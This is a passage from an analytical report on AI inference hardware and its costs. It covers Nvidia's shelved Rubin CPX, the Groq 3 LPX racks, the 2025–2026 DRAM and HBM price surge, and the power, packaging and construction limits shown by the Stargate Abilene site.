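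The table compares CPX with the main Rubin chip and with the Groq 3 chip that Nvidia later chose for decode. Arithmetic speeds are for 4-bit numbers on the two Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers on the Groq chip, and exclude any speedup from skipping zeros.

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Arithmetic speed | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 288 GB of HBM | 20.5 TB/s | 33 petaFLOP/s | 1,600 |
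| Rubin CPX | 128 GB of GDDR7 | 2 TB/s | 20 petaFLOP/s | 10,000 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB on the chip | 150 TB/s | 1.2 petaFLOP/s | 8 |

CPX has 60% of Rubin's arithmetic speed but a tenth of its memory speed. It has less than half as much memory as Rubin, and its GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as Rubin's HBM, so Patel and colleagues estimate that its memory costs a fifth as much. CPX also needs only one large piece of silicon and avoids the advanced packaging that connects HBM to a processor. They expected it to be much cheaper to make than Rubin. If both chips reached the same share of their rated arithmetic speed, CPX would be the better buy for prefill at any price below 60% of Rubin's.

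Nvidia also claimed that CPX would process attention three times as fast as the GB300. In *Rubin CPX*, Lockwood links the speedup to faster circuits for exponentials, which attention uses to turn scores into proportions. Faster attention would help most with long inputs.

Leaving out NVLink, the fast connection between the chips in a rack, also saved money. Patel and colleagues estimate that it costs about $8,000 per chip. Prefill doesn't need it if each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip. With DeepSeek-V3, each chip then passes on only 7 KB per token. A CPX's ordinary link could carry that data for 18 million tokens per second, while its processor could handle at most 268,000. However, the first token takes longer to arrive because the input has to pass through the chips one after another.

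Nvidia planned to sell CPX in two forms. One was a rack with 144 CPX chips and 72 Rubins, which would draw about 370 kW, nearly twice as much as a rack with Rubins alone. The other was a separate rack of CPX chips that customers could add to their existing Rubin racks.

Nvidia claimed that $100 million spent on the combined rack could bring in as much as $5 billion in revenue, or 50 times the spending. This sales projection looks very optimistic, since the 88–89% margin estimated for Claude Mythos 5 implies revenue of only about nine times the cost of serving.

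### Why Nvidia shelved it

Nvidia had planned to release CPX at the end of 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reports that the chip was absent from both the keynote and the slides at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. In a press session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice-president for data-centre computing, said the company had "pulled CPX" to concentrate on faster decode that year, because it could bring out only so many chips at once. Buck called CPX "still a good idea" that would reduce the cost of prefill, but said that ordinary GPUs, Nvidia's general-purpose AI chips, were sufficient for prefill for now. Operators can shorten the wait for the first token by adding more GPUs.

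In *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, Zuhair gives a different reason, that demand had moved from long contexts towards getting the first token quickly. This doesn't fit what Buck said, since he described a faster first token as the whole purpose of CPX and expected the next tier of agents to need contexts of 400,000 to 500,000 tokens.

Zuhair also reports that a similar chip may arrive with Feynman, Nvidia's 2028 generation, and that Nvidia had considered replacing the GDDR7 with HBM. Buck said only that Nvidia would think more about CPX in the next generation. A version with HBM would lose much of the saving that justified the original.

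### How Groq 3 LPX works

The replacement, Groq 3 LPX, speeds up a different phase. It is a rack of 256 LPUs (language processing units), which the startup Groq designed to keep the model in SRAM, a very fast type of memory on the processor itself. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*.

SRAM takes up so much silicon that each LPU has room for only 0.5 GB. But the chip can read all of it in about 3 microseconds, while a Rubin takes 14 milliseconds to read its HBM. With 8-bit weights, four users are enough to keep an LPU busy, compared with about 300 for an H100. This is because each user's token takes two operations for every byte of weights read, and an LPU can perform eight operations in the time it takes to read a byte. The LPU therefore suits work in which a few users want answers very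 quickly.

The weakness of LPUs is memory capacity. A whole rack has 128 GB of SRAM, so a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need eight racks just to hold the weights. Patel and colleagues judge that LPUs on their own are too expensive for serving tokens in bulk, because weights fill most of the memory and leave little for users' caches.

Nvidia therefore divides each layer of the model between two kinds of chip. The Rubin GPUs compute attention and keep the KV cache in HBM. The LPUs run the feed-forward step, which follows attention and multiplies each token by the layer's weights. This step holds most of the weights in models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

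The work is divided this way because attention needs a lot of memory for users' separate caches, whereas the feed-forward step needs only the weights, which all users share. Moving those weights to the LPUs also frees HBM for more caches. The GPUs can then serve more users at once, so each expert processes more tokens each time its weights are read.

For each new token, the GPUs compute attention at each layer and select the experts. They send the intermediate results to the LPUs that hold those experts, and the LPUs return their outputs for the next layer. To avoid idle time, the system divides users into small groups so the GPUs can work on one group while the LPUs work on another.

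The network has to be extremely fast. At 1,000 tokens per second, a model with 61 layers, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has only 16 microseconds per layer for attention, the feed-forward step and both trips between racks. According to Patel and colleagues, speculative decoding usually produces 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass, which would allow up to about 33 microseconds per layer. They warn that traffic between GPUs and LPUs can become the bottleneck.

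Nvidia describes two other ways to combine the racks.

| Arrangement | Work of the Rubin GPUs | Work of the LPUs | Data sent between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting each layer | Prefill, attention and cache storage | Feed-forward step | Intermediate results, at each full-attention layer |
| Splitting prefill from decode | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Speculative decoding | Checking the proposed tokens with the large model | Proposing tokens with a small model | Proposed tokens and corrections |

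Splitting each layer is the main proposal for large models with long contexts. Buck said that two LPX racks and one Rubin rack could reach about 1,000 tokens per second, a speed that would take dozens of LPX racks on their own. Buck had been discussing a trillion-parameter model, which would take up about 500 GB even with 4-bit weights, but two LPX racks have only 256 GB of SRAM. Either the GPUs would also have to do much of the feed-forward work, or the claim applies to a smaller model.

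### Speed and cost

Nvidia announced on 24 August 2026 that LPX was in full production, and shared the first independent speed test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and services, tested a system running Google's Gemma 4 31B in one of Nvidia's own data centres. With 100,000 tokens of context, the system generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second for a single user. The next fastest service, from the chip maker Cerebras, generated 882, according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026).

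The comparison is biased in Nvidia's favour. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Artificial Analysis tested Nvidia's system through a private connection before release, while the competing figures came from public services with paying customers.

The result does support Nvidia's claim that a longer context barely slows the system. With 10,000 tokens of context, the speed was 3,382 tokens per second, about the same as with 100,000. At the rack's rated memory speed, its chips together can read Gemma's weights in less than two microseconds, even in 16-bit storage, yet each token took about 290 microseconds. Most of the time must have gone on arithmetic and on passing results between chips, so a larger cache made little difference. Nvidia expects the speed to hold at several hundred thousand tokens, but Artificial Analysis tested nothing beyond 100,000.

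Gemma 4 31B is also small enough to fit in one LPX rack, so the test gives no evidence about dividing layers between LPUs and GPUs, Nvidia's proposed method for serving much larger models. Nvidia's published result for a two-trillion-parameter model is a projection.

Serving each user faster reduces total output. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report from the Hot Chips conference, gives Nvidia's figure of 11,000 tokens per second for a whole rack running a model of this size, enough for only about three users at the speed in the test. Epoch AI estimates that an older GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, which has a similar number of active parameters. Each user then gets as few as 35 tokens per second, with a short input. The conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the GPU rack produces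 far more tokens in total. Nvidia's charts, as ServeTheHome describes them, show the same pattern when the two racks work together. Adding LPUs raises the highest speed per user up to fivefold, but total output per watt falls as the LPUs do more of the work.

LPX is therefore a way to sell faster tokens rather than cheaper ones. Nvidia says popular coding agents run at roughly 60 tokens per second. At that speed, a typical 214-token output takes 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds at the speed in the test. An agent that makes hundreds of calls would finish much sooner, although it would still have to wait for its programs and tests to run.

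Nvidia suggests that customers will pay a premium for faster tokens. daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response* mentions prices of up to $45 per million tokens. Nvidia projects ten times as much revenue per watt when LPX works alongside Rubin, but this depends on the token prices it assumes. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) objects that revenue per gigawatt leaves out the cost of the equipment. Nvidia tends to price its chips by the value they bring, so Lockwood suggests that Rubin could cost nearly five times as much per watt as the previous generation. Much of any gain would then go to Nvidia instead of the companies serving the models.

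Nvidia's most relevant claim for long contexts is that its Rubin rack without LPUs can produce up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on a coding workload with 140,000 tokens of context. Each Rubin chip's memory is only about 2.6 times as fast as the GB300's, so faster memory can't explain most of that gain. The advantage grows as users demand more speed, which suggests the largest figures come from speeds the GB300 rack can barely reach.

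LPX has one clear benefit for supply. Samsung makes the current LPUs, and they contain no HBM. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia can therefore produce them without drawing on its limited supplies of HBM and of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its GPUs. A later version will move to TSMC and lose part of that benefit.

### Storing idle caches

Much of the cost of long contexts comes from keeping caches between requests. A coding agent may wait minutes for a test to finish or for its user to reply, and its cache takes up space the whole time. The serving software can move an idle cache to the server's ordinary memory, then to flash drives, and load it back when the next request arrives.

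Suppose a model has a cache of 230 KB per token, the guess used for Mythos 5. A session with 119,000 tokens would have a 27 GB cache. If the provider deleted it, a single GB300 would need about 103 seconds to process the input again, at a cost of roughly 9 cents. If the provider stored it on flash drives instead, an 800-gigabit-per-second network link could load it in about 0.3 seconds, as long as enough drives were read in parallel to keep up with the link.

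Flash can't replace HBM for active requests, because decode reads the cache at every step. Reading it over the same link would make each step take more than a quarter of a second.

Nvidia sells a storage system for prompt caching, now called CMX, which places flash drives close to the GPU racks. It fills the gap between a server's own memory, which is fast but small, and the data centre's shared storage. Patel and colleagues describe it as ordinary storage servers, rebranded and fitted with a different network card. If so, other suppliers can offer much the same thing, and prompt caching doesn't depend on Nvidia's product.

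### Other companies' chips

In 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CPX would force Nvidia's competitors to redo their plans, because they would all need prefill chips of their own. Nvidia shelved CPX around the time that a competitor acting on this prediction would have been starting work on such a chip.

Amazon is also pairing its own Trainium 3 chip with a Cerebras chip that takes up a whole silicon wafer, according to daily.dev. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras serves some of OpenAI's models.

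Google's advantage is in connecting large numbers of chips. Patel and colleagues put its largest scale-up system at 9,216 TPU chips, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack, and the connections are among the cheapest per chip. A system that size gives Google many ways to divide up a model and its caches. Patel and colleagues still thought Google would benefit from a separate prefill chip.

Anthropic uses both Amazon's and Google's chips. It runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs, according to Peake. A provider with this choice can match its hardware to the work without waiting for Nvidia to release a specialised chip.

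### When the mix of work changes

The amount of prefill for each output token depends heavily on software. With prompt caching, the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded needed about 12.5 fresh input tokens per output token, compared with 128 in Epoch AI's longest case. A provider with enough prefill chips for the higher ratio would need only about a tenth of them to produce the same output at the lower one. Caching may partly explain why GPUs were sufficient for prefill, although Buck didn't mention it.

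Changes in model design can push the ratio the other way. For example, DeepSeek-V4's small cache leaves prefill as the main limit when inputs have not been processed before. Prompt caching and compressed attention both spread much faster than a company can design and manufacture a chip.

Patel and colleagues had identified this risk when Nvidia announced CPX. The combined rack had two CPX chips for every Rubin, and the owner could not change that ratio. Separate CPX racks were more flexible because customers could choose how many to buy. But surplus CPX chips would have been poor at decode, because their memory was only a tenth as fast as Rubin's. Operators can move ordinary GPUs from prefill to decode whenever demand changes.

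Zhao and Liu (2026), by contrast, estimate in *Heterogeneous Computing* that chatbots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer differ so much in their need for arithmetic and memory that no single chip can serve them all efficiently. They propose connecting separate pools of processors and memory, so that operators can change the balance between the two without waiting for new hardware. This would remove the main objection to specialised chips, but it depends on optical links that are still in development.

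If Buck's account is right, Nvidia cancelled CPX because it expected to gain more from faster decode. The cancellation doesn't show that prefill chips are a bad idea, since CPX never reached the market. But plans for specialised hardware can change within six months, so forecasts of cheaper long contexts shouldn't rely on an announced chip.

LPX carries a similar risk because its value depends on customers paying for speed. Buck said LPX would add nothing for several common uses, including simple chatbots and work that can wait, and that the standard Rubin rack could serve everything. Nvidia sells LPX as an optional add-on and doesn't prescribe a ratio of LPX to Rubin racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*. Customers can therefore start with a few LPX racks, and most long-context work will probably stay on general-purpose chips.

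## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Most leading AI chips depend on HBM to hold their KV caches, though Groq's LPUs do without it. The companies that make HBM also make ordinary computer memory, on the same kind of silicon wafers. From the second half of 2025 they could not meet demand, and by autumn 2026 most memory cost several times as much as a year earlier. But HBM was still getting cheaper in mid-2026, and most of its price rise will come in 2027.

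### How HBM is made and who makes it

HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers and phones. Manufacturers form DRAM circuits on wafers and cut the wafers into dies. For HBM, they also run thousands of metal-filled channels through each die and bond eight, twelve or more dies into a stack. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, exchanges 2,048 bits at a time with the processor, compared with 64 for an ordinary server module.

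The channels and the wide connection that provide this speed take up silicon area that could have stored data. One faulty die or bond can also ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers had a 1% chance of failing, the manufacturer would lose about 11% of its stacks.

*A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) reports a Micron executive's estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, estimates that HBM takes 22% of DRAM wafers in 2026 but supplies only 9% of the bits, which implies a similar ratio of 2.9. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore uses wafer capacity that could have produced almost three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

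Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). New competitors need expensive factories and long experience with the process, and their HBM must also pass each chip designer's tests. The strongest challenger is the Chinese company CXMT, with about 9% of revenue, mostly from ordinary DRAM. GII Research's *Global HBM Market Forecast* notes that restrictions on equipment hold back Chinese suppliers.

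A new factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. Forecasters disagree about when the next ones will noticeably increase supply. TrendForce expects some new factories to add output in the second half of 2027, the research firm Counterpoint expects the main ones to start in 2028, and Rojas cites a Deloitte forecast of 2029 or 2030. Existing sites can increase output sooner. SK hynix, for example, plans to have its M15X plant at full capacity by the end of 2026.

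### Ordinary memory rose first

Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. TrendForce put it at $192.6 billion, up from the $41.4 billion it reported for the same quarter of 2025 in *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025).

Most of this came from higher prices, but the exact increase is uncertain. Counterpoint says that shipments rose about 4%, but 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies that this is growth since the previous quarter, so it can't be combined with the 369% annual increase to calculate the price rise. If shipments grew by 10 to 25% over the full year, the average price was 3.8 to 4.3 times as high as a year earlier.

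The steepest rise came in the first quarter of 2026, when contract prices for ordinary DRAM went up 93 to 98%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). AI agents are part of the reason. The programs that run an agent's commands and tests use general-purpose processors with ordinary memory, so more agents mean more demand for both kinds of DRAM. According to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), AI data centres used to have four GPUs for every general-purpose processor and now have two.

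TrendForce puts the shortage behind these prices at only 1 to 2% of demand in 2026. Prices could still multiply because factories can't add much output within a year, and a cloud company would rather pay several times more for memory than leave its servers unfinished.

### HBM caught up late

Manufacturers negotiate HBM prices once a year, so HBM missed most of this rise. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected HBM prices to fall in 2026, because three suppliers were competing to sell the HBM3E generation and buyers had plenty in stock. As forecast, HBM was cheaper in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint's figures in GamesBeat's *DRAM chip prices expected to rise again as agentic AI grows* (2026).

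From early 2026, a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of server DRAM. Suppliers could threaten to move wafers back to ordinary memory, which gave them a strong position in negotiations for 2027. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) relays a Korean newspaper's report that the price of a 36 GB stack will rise from $600 to $1,300. *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor heard similar prices at an industry conference, with SK hynix charging Nvidia $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, apparently for delivery in 2027.

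| Memory | Period | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM (a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip) | October 2025 | $4.35 |
| Ordinary DRAM (the same chip) | September 2026 | $24 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | $17 |
| HBM4 | 2027 | $32–40 |

For part of 2026, some ordinary memory cost more per gigabyte than HBM4. In mid-2025, HBM3E had cost more than four times as much as DDR5.

None of the HBM prices is official. SK hynix said in October that it had settled 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers, but it didn't publish them. Other forecasts of the 2027 price increase range from more than 50% to 140%.

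### Servers and cloud budgets

The higher prices have reached buyers of whole servers. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that manufacturers raised prices months after customers had signed contracts, and that servers with general-purpose processors and a lot of memory had tripled in price. Nvidia reportedly plans to charge over 15% more for its AI servers from early 2027, according to TrendForce (2026).

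Nvidia is paying part of the increase in memory prices for now because it can't easily reprice orders it has already accepted. According to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*, the company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72% in a single quarter.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that memory will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows 98% and then another 50%. If the total was $100 in 2025, it would be $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would account for $93 in 2026 and $202 in 2027, so spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95.

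So spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall by about 9% in 2027. That would be an abrupt change, since Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. The 68% is probably too high. SemiAnalysis forecast a share of about 30% for 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Today. But it assumed that DRAM prices would somewhat more than double that year, and TrendForce now expects server DRAM prices to rise about 270%. The true share for 2026 may lie between the two estimates.

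### What this adds to a million-token cache

The cost estimate for Claude Mythos 5 used a guess of 230 KB of cache per token, or 230 GB for a million tokens. The table shows the hourly cost of memory for that cache and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compressed cache of 4.9 GB. Each figure is the memory's purchase price divided by 43,800 hours, which assumes that the memory lasts five years and always holds a cache. The later price for server DRAM starts from the $450 that a 64 GB module cost in late 2025 and adds TrendForce's forecast rise for 2026. The $450 price comes from GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026).

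| Memory | Price per gigabyte | Hourly cost, 230 GB cache | Hourly cost, 4.9 GB cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, 2026 to 2027 | $17 to $36 | 9 to 19 cents | 0.2 to 0.4 cents |
| Server DRAM, end of 2025 to end of 2026 | $7 to $26 | 4 to 14 cents | 0.1 to 0.3 cents |

The HBM for the larger cache will cost about $4,500 more to buy, or 10 cents more per hour. Renting the share of a GB300 that holds this cache costs about $2.60 an hour, so this adds roughly 4%. If Nvidia raised its prices to keep a 72% margin on the more expensive memory, the increase would be about 36 cents, or 14%. These amounts would double if the memory held caches only half the time. Even then, the increase would be small compared with the $10 that Anthropic charges to read a million fresh tokens with Mythos 5.

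The direct effect on the cost of long contexts is therefore modest and applies only to new equipment. A shortage can do more harm by limiting how much memory each chip gets.

### How buyers respond

Nvidia is considering putting less HBM in Rubin Ultra, its next large chip. Cantor's contacts said Nvidia preferred eight-layer stacks to twelve-layer ones because supply was short and it wanted to keep shipments at about 15 million GPUs. Samsung and SK hynix aim to begin volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026).

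With the same dies, an eight-layer stack holds a third less than a twelve-layer one. The space for caches shrinks by more than a third, because the weights still need the same amount of room. In the Mythos 5 estimate, the weights fill 10 TB of a rack's roughly 21 TB of HBM, and the rack serves 87 requests with 500,000 tokens each. With 14 TB, it could serve only about 30. Each reading of the weights would then serve a third as many users, and an output token would cost roughly twice as much. A provider could avoid much of this by spreading one copy of the weights over more chips, or by using a model with a smaller cache, such as DeepSeek-V4.

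Moving idle caches to flash drives saves HBM, but flash has also become much more expensive. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that flash revenue rose about 400% in a year on 14% more bits, which implies that the average price rose 4.4-fold, about as much as the price of DRAM. Flash therefore still saves about the same proportion of the cost of ordinary memory, but a smaller proportion of the cost of HBM, at least until the 2027 prices take effect.

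The largest buyers have turned to long-term contracts. Nearly half of DRAM purchases now come under agreements that cap the price, according to Evertiq. In return, suppliers get price floors, and SK hynix also asks for deposits or similar guarantees (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Smaller buyers can't make commitments on that scale, so they have to compete for the remaining supply.

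### Scarcity or glut

Memory makers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond, according to TechRadar. Counterpoint expects high prices throughout 2027, and TrendForce expects the gap between supply and demand to widen that year even though it projects 27% more server DRAM and HBM. Some of Cantor's contacts said demand was growing 5 to 10 percentage points faster than supply and could keep doing so for a long time. Some of these sources are suppliers, who benefit from such forecasts because customers who fear shortages order early and pay deposits.

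Other analysts worry that the new factories could leave the industry with too much capacity. Memory shortages have repeatedly led to overbuilding and then collapsing prices, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, names overcapacity as a risk this time too. CIGI reports hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers, so some of today's orders may not reflect real use. Investors seem to share the concern. By early November, SK hynix's shares had fallen by more than half from their mid-year high despite record profits, according to 钛媒体's *史上最好的一份财报*.

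Fear of a glut also makes one less likely, because it has made chip makers cautious about expanding. The analyst Ben Bajarin said in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity". Price floors and deposits give suppliers some protection, and TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that the market has become less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity.

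The two forecasts mostly concern different years. Scarcity through 2027 is the safer prediction, because few factories can open before then and buyers have already committed to much of the output. The flash shortage may ease first, since TrendForce expects flash prices to start falling in the second half of 2027. From 2028 the outcome depends more on whether cloud companies can keep paying, and TrendForce notes that some already spend more cash than they bring in. If they cut back just as new factories open, prices could fall a long way. SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it could sell memory for much less without making a loss.

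## What limits the building of AI data centres

AI chips need a building that can power and cool them. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example of what such a building requires, because Epoch AI has tracked its construction through satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings.

### The Abilene site

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

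The Stargate campus in Abilene has eight buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each supplies its computers with about 103 MW, or 824 MW of IT power in total. Cooling and other equipment bring the site's total capacity to about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips, enough for six of the buildings. The first two buildings appear to hold the older B200, so the site has about 400,000 chips, equivalent to a million H100s.

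Epoch AI puts the cost at $31.2 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Its figures for a site full of Google's TPUs give the same cost per gigawatt, so the $31.2 billion is probably a standard estimate rather than a record of what the companies spent.

| Date | Stage | IT power in use | Estimated cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 | – |
| September 2025 | Building 1 running | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
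| December 2025 | Building 2 running | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 running | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 running | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 running | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

Building 1 of Crusoe's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas took 16 months from land clearing to operation. The original plan was to power the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and finish all eight by mid-2026, according to DCD's *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. Building 1 was about three months late, Building 2 six months, and the last two buildings about four months.

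The date for the last two buildings is an estimate. On 10 September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight, but gave no date for the others. Epoch AI assumed Building 8 would need seven more months after reaching a stage that Building 3 had reached the previous September. Building 3 took nearly eight months from that stage, according to Epoch AI's timeline, and at the same pace Building 8 would be ready in late November. Either way, the whole site was probably running by December 2026.

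Most of the delay seems to have come after the outer structures were up. Crusoe had 7,000 people working on the site and finished the frame of the last building in November 2025, according to W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. In late July 2026, workers were still fitting out four of the buildings. Building 1 had its cooling equipment by June 2025, but the interior work wasn't due to finish until September. A shortage of grid power probably didn't delay the first two buildings, because an existing 200 MW substation could supply both.

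OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the expansion, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that it will provide 672 MW of IT power by the end of 2027. Nvidia and Meta had also reportedly shown interest, so the site, which already had power and a builder, had several potential tenants.

### How much a gigawatt can write

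According to the estimate for Claude Mythos 5, generating a million output tokens takes 3.8 chip-hours when requests average 500,000 tokens. Abilene has about 490,000 chips per gigawatt of IT power, or 340,000 per gigawatt of total capacity, so a site with 450,000 GB300s would be roughly a gigawatt site. It could generate roughly 118 billion output tokens an hour, or 33 million per second. Its 6,250 racks would serve about 540,000 requests at once, each receiving some 60 tokens per second.

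That assumes the chips only generate output tokens. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, agents sent about 12.5 fresh input tokens for every output token. The table adds the work of processing this input (prefill), then replaces two of the more generous assumptions in the Mythos 5 estimate.

| Assumptions | Chip-hours per million output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
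| Output only | 3.8 | 33 million |
| With prefill of fresh input | 6.8 | 18 million |
| Also with attention arithmetic as in Llama 3 405B | 11.6 | 11 million |
| Also with memory at 30% of rated speed | 16.6 | 7.5 million |

Even the lowest figure assumes that every chip serves users around the clock, with none out of service or needed for training and research. But with a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V4's, the same chips could generate more than six times as many tokens, not counting prefill.

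Later sites will also provide more computing power per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* covers a second Texas site, 20 km from the one at Abilene, which had no computers running in July 2026. The second site should eventually have 1.4 GW of IT power and the equivalent of 3.6 million H100s, about twice as much computing power per gigawatt as at Abilene, because its chips will be newer.

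### Grid connections and power equipment

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA's earlier projection, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, was 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025. Growth from 485 to 1,000 would add an average demand of 59 GW, about as much as 50 sites the size of Abilene would use at full power.

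In the IEA projection cited earlier, electricity use by AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, which is far too little to sustain the current growth in computing. From Abilene to Shackelford, computing per gigawatt should rise about 1.45-fold a year. If that pace held for five years, three times the electricity would support about 19 times the computing. But the world's total AI computing speed has been growing 3.4-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 450 in five years. Sustaining that growth would take about 70 times as much electricity as in 2025, so growth in computing will almost certainly slow before 2030, even if the IEA's projection proves much too low.

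The IEA attributes its modest projection to bottlenecks that have made faster growth less likely in the near term, despite booming investment. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, along with planning systems that can't keep up with the number of projects. A chart in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) measures the resulting delays in years, whereas Building 1 at Abilene took 16 months. A developer that starts the building and its power supply at the same time may therefore finish the building first.

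Delays in connecting to the grid affect many projects besides AI data centres. More than 2,500 GW of projects are in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The total includes power stations and storage as well as data centres, so it doesn't measure unmet demand for computing. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. A flexible connection would suit a data centre that can run on its own generators or batteries when the grid is short of power.

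Many developers avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own electricity. At Abilene, Crusoe applied in January 2025 to build a 360.5 MW gas plant, which looked complete in satellite images 14 months later. Lockwood describes the plant as backup power, while Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* treats it as a regular source alongside the Texas grid. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) finds that at least three of the seven American Stargate sites will use on-site gas, which probably saves time but costs more.

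On-site generation also faces shortages. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The article also cites an IEA estimate that on-site gas plants could supply data centres with 15 to 27 GW by 2030. If they ran constantly, they would meet a quarter to a half of the projected growth in demand.

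Gas can also be hard to get. Stargate's site in New Mexico may open one or two years late because of problems supplying gas to its fuel cells, according to a SemiAnalysis report described in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). At 2.45 GW, the site is twice the size of Abilene.

Local politics can stop a project. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, and residents oppose the Stargate site in Michigan. In August 2026, Industrial Info Resources reported a new moratorium on data centre approvals in Texas, but expected it to have little effect on the nearly $90 billion of projects already under construction there (*Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*).

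### Chip packaging

Advanced packaging, the step that connects an AI processor to its HBM, needs its own factories and equipment. A company can therefore have enough processors and memory but be unable to turn them all into finished chips.

In 2024, Epoch AI named packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limits on chip production, and the IEA still listed both as bottlenecks in 2026. Processors were easier to get. One 2025 estimate, from a reply to an essay discussed below, is that AI used only 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, so chip designers could order more processors as fast as packaging and memory allowed.

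This spare capacity won't last if chip production keeps growing quickly. According to another reply to the same essay, processor factories are likely to become a limit around 2028. More packaging lines would not help then, because there would be too few processors to package.

### Capital

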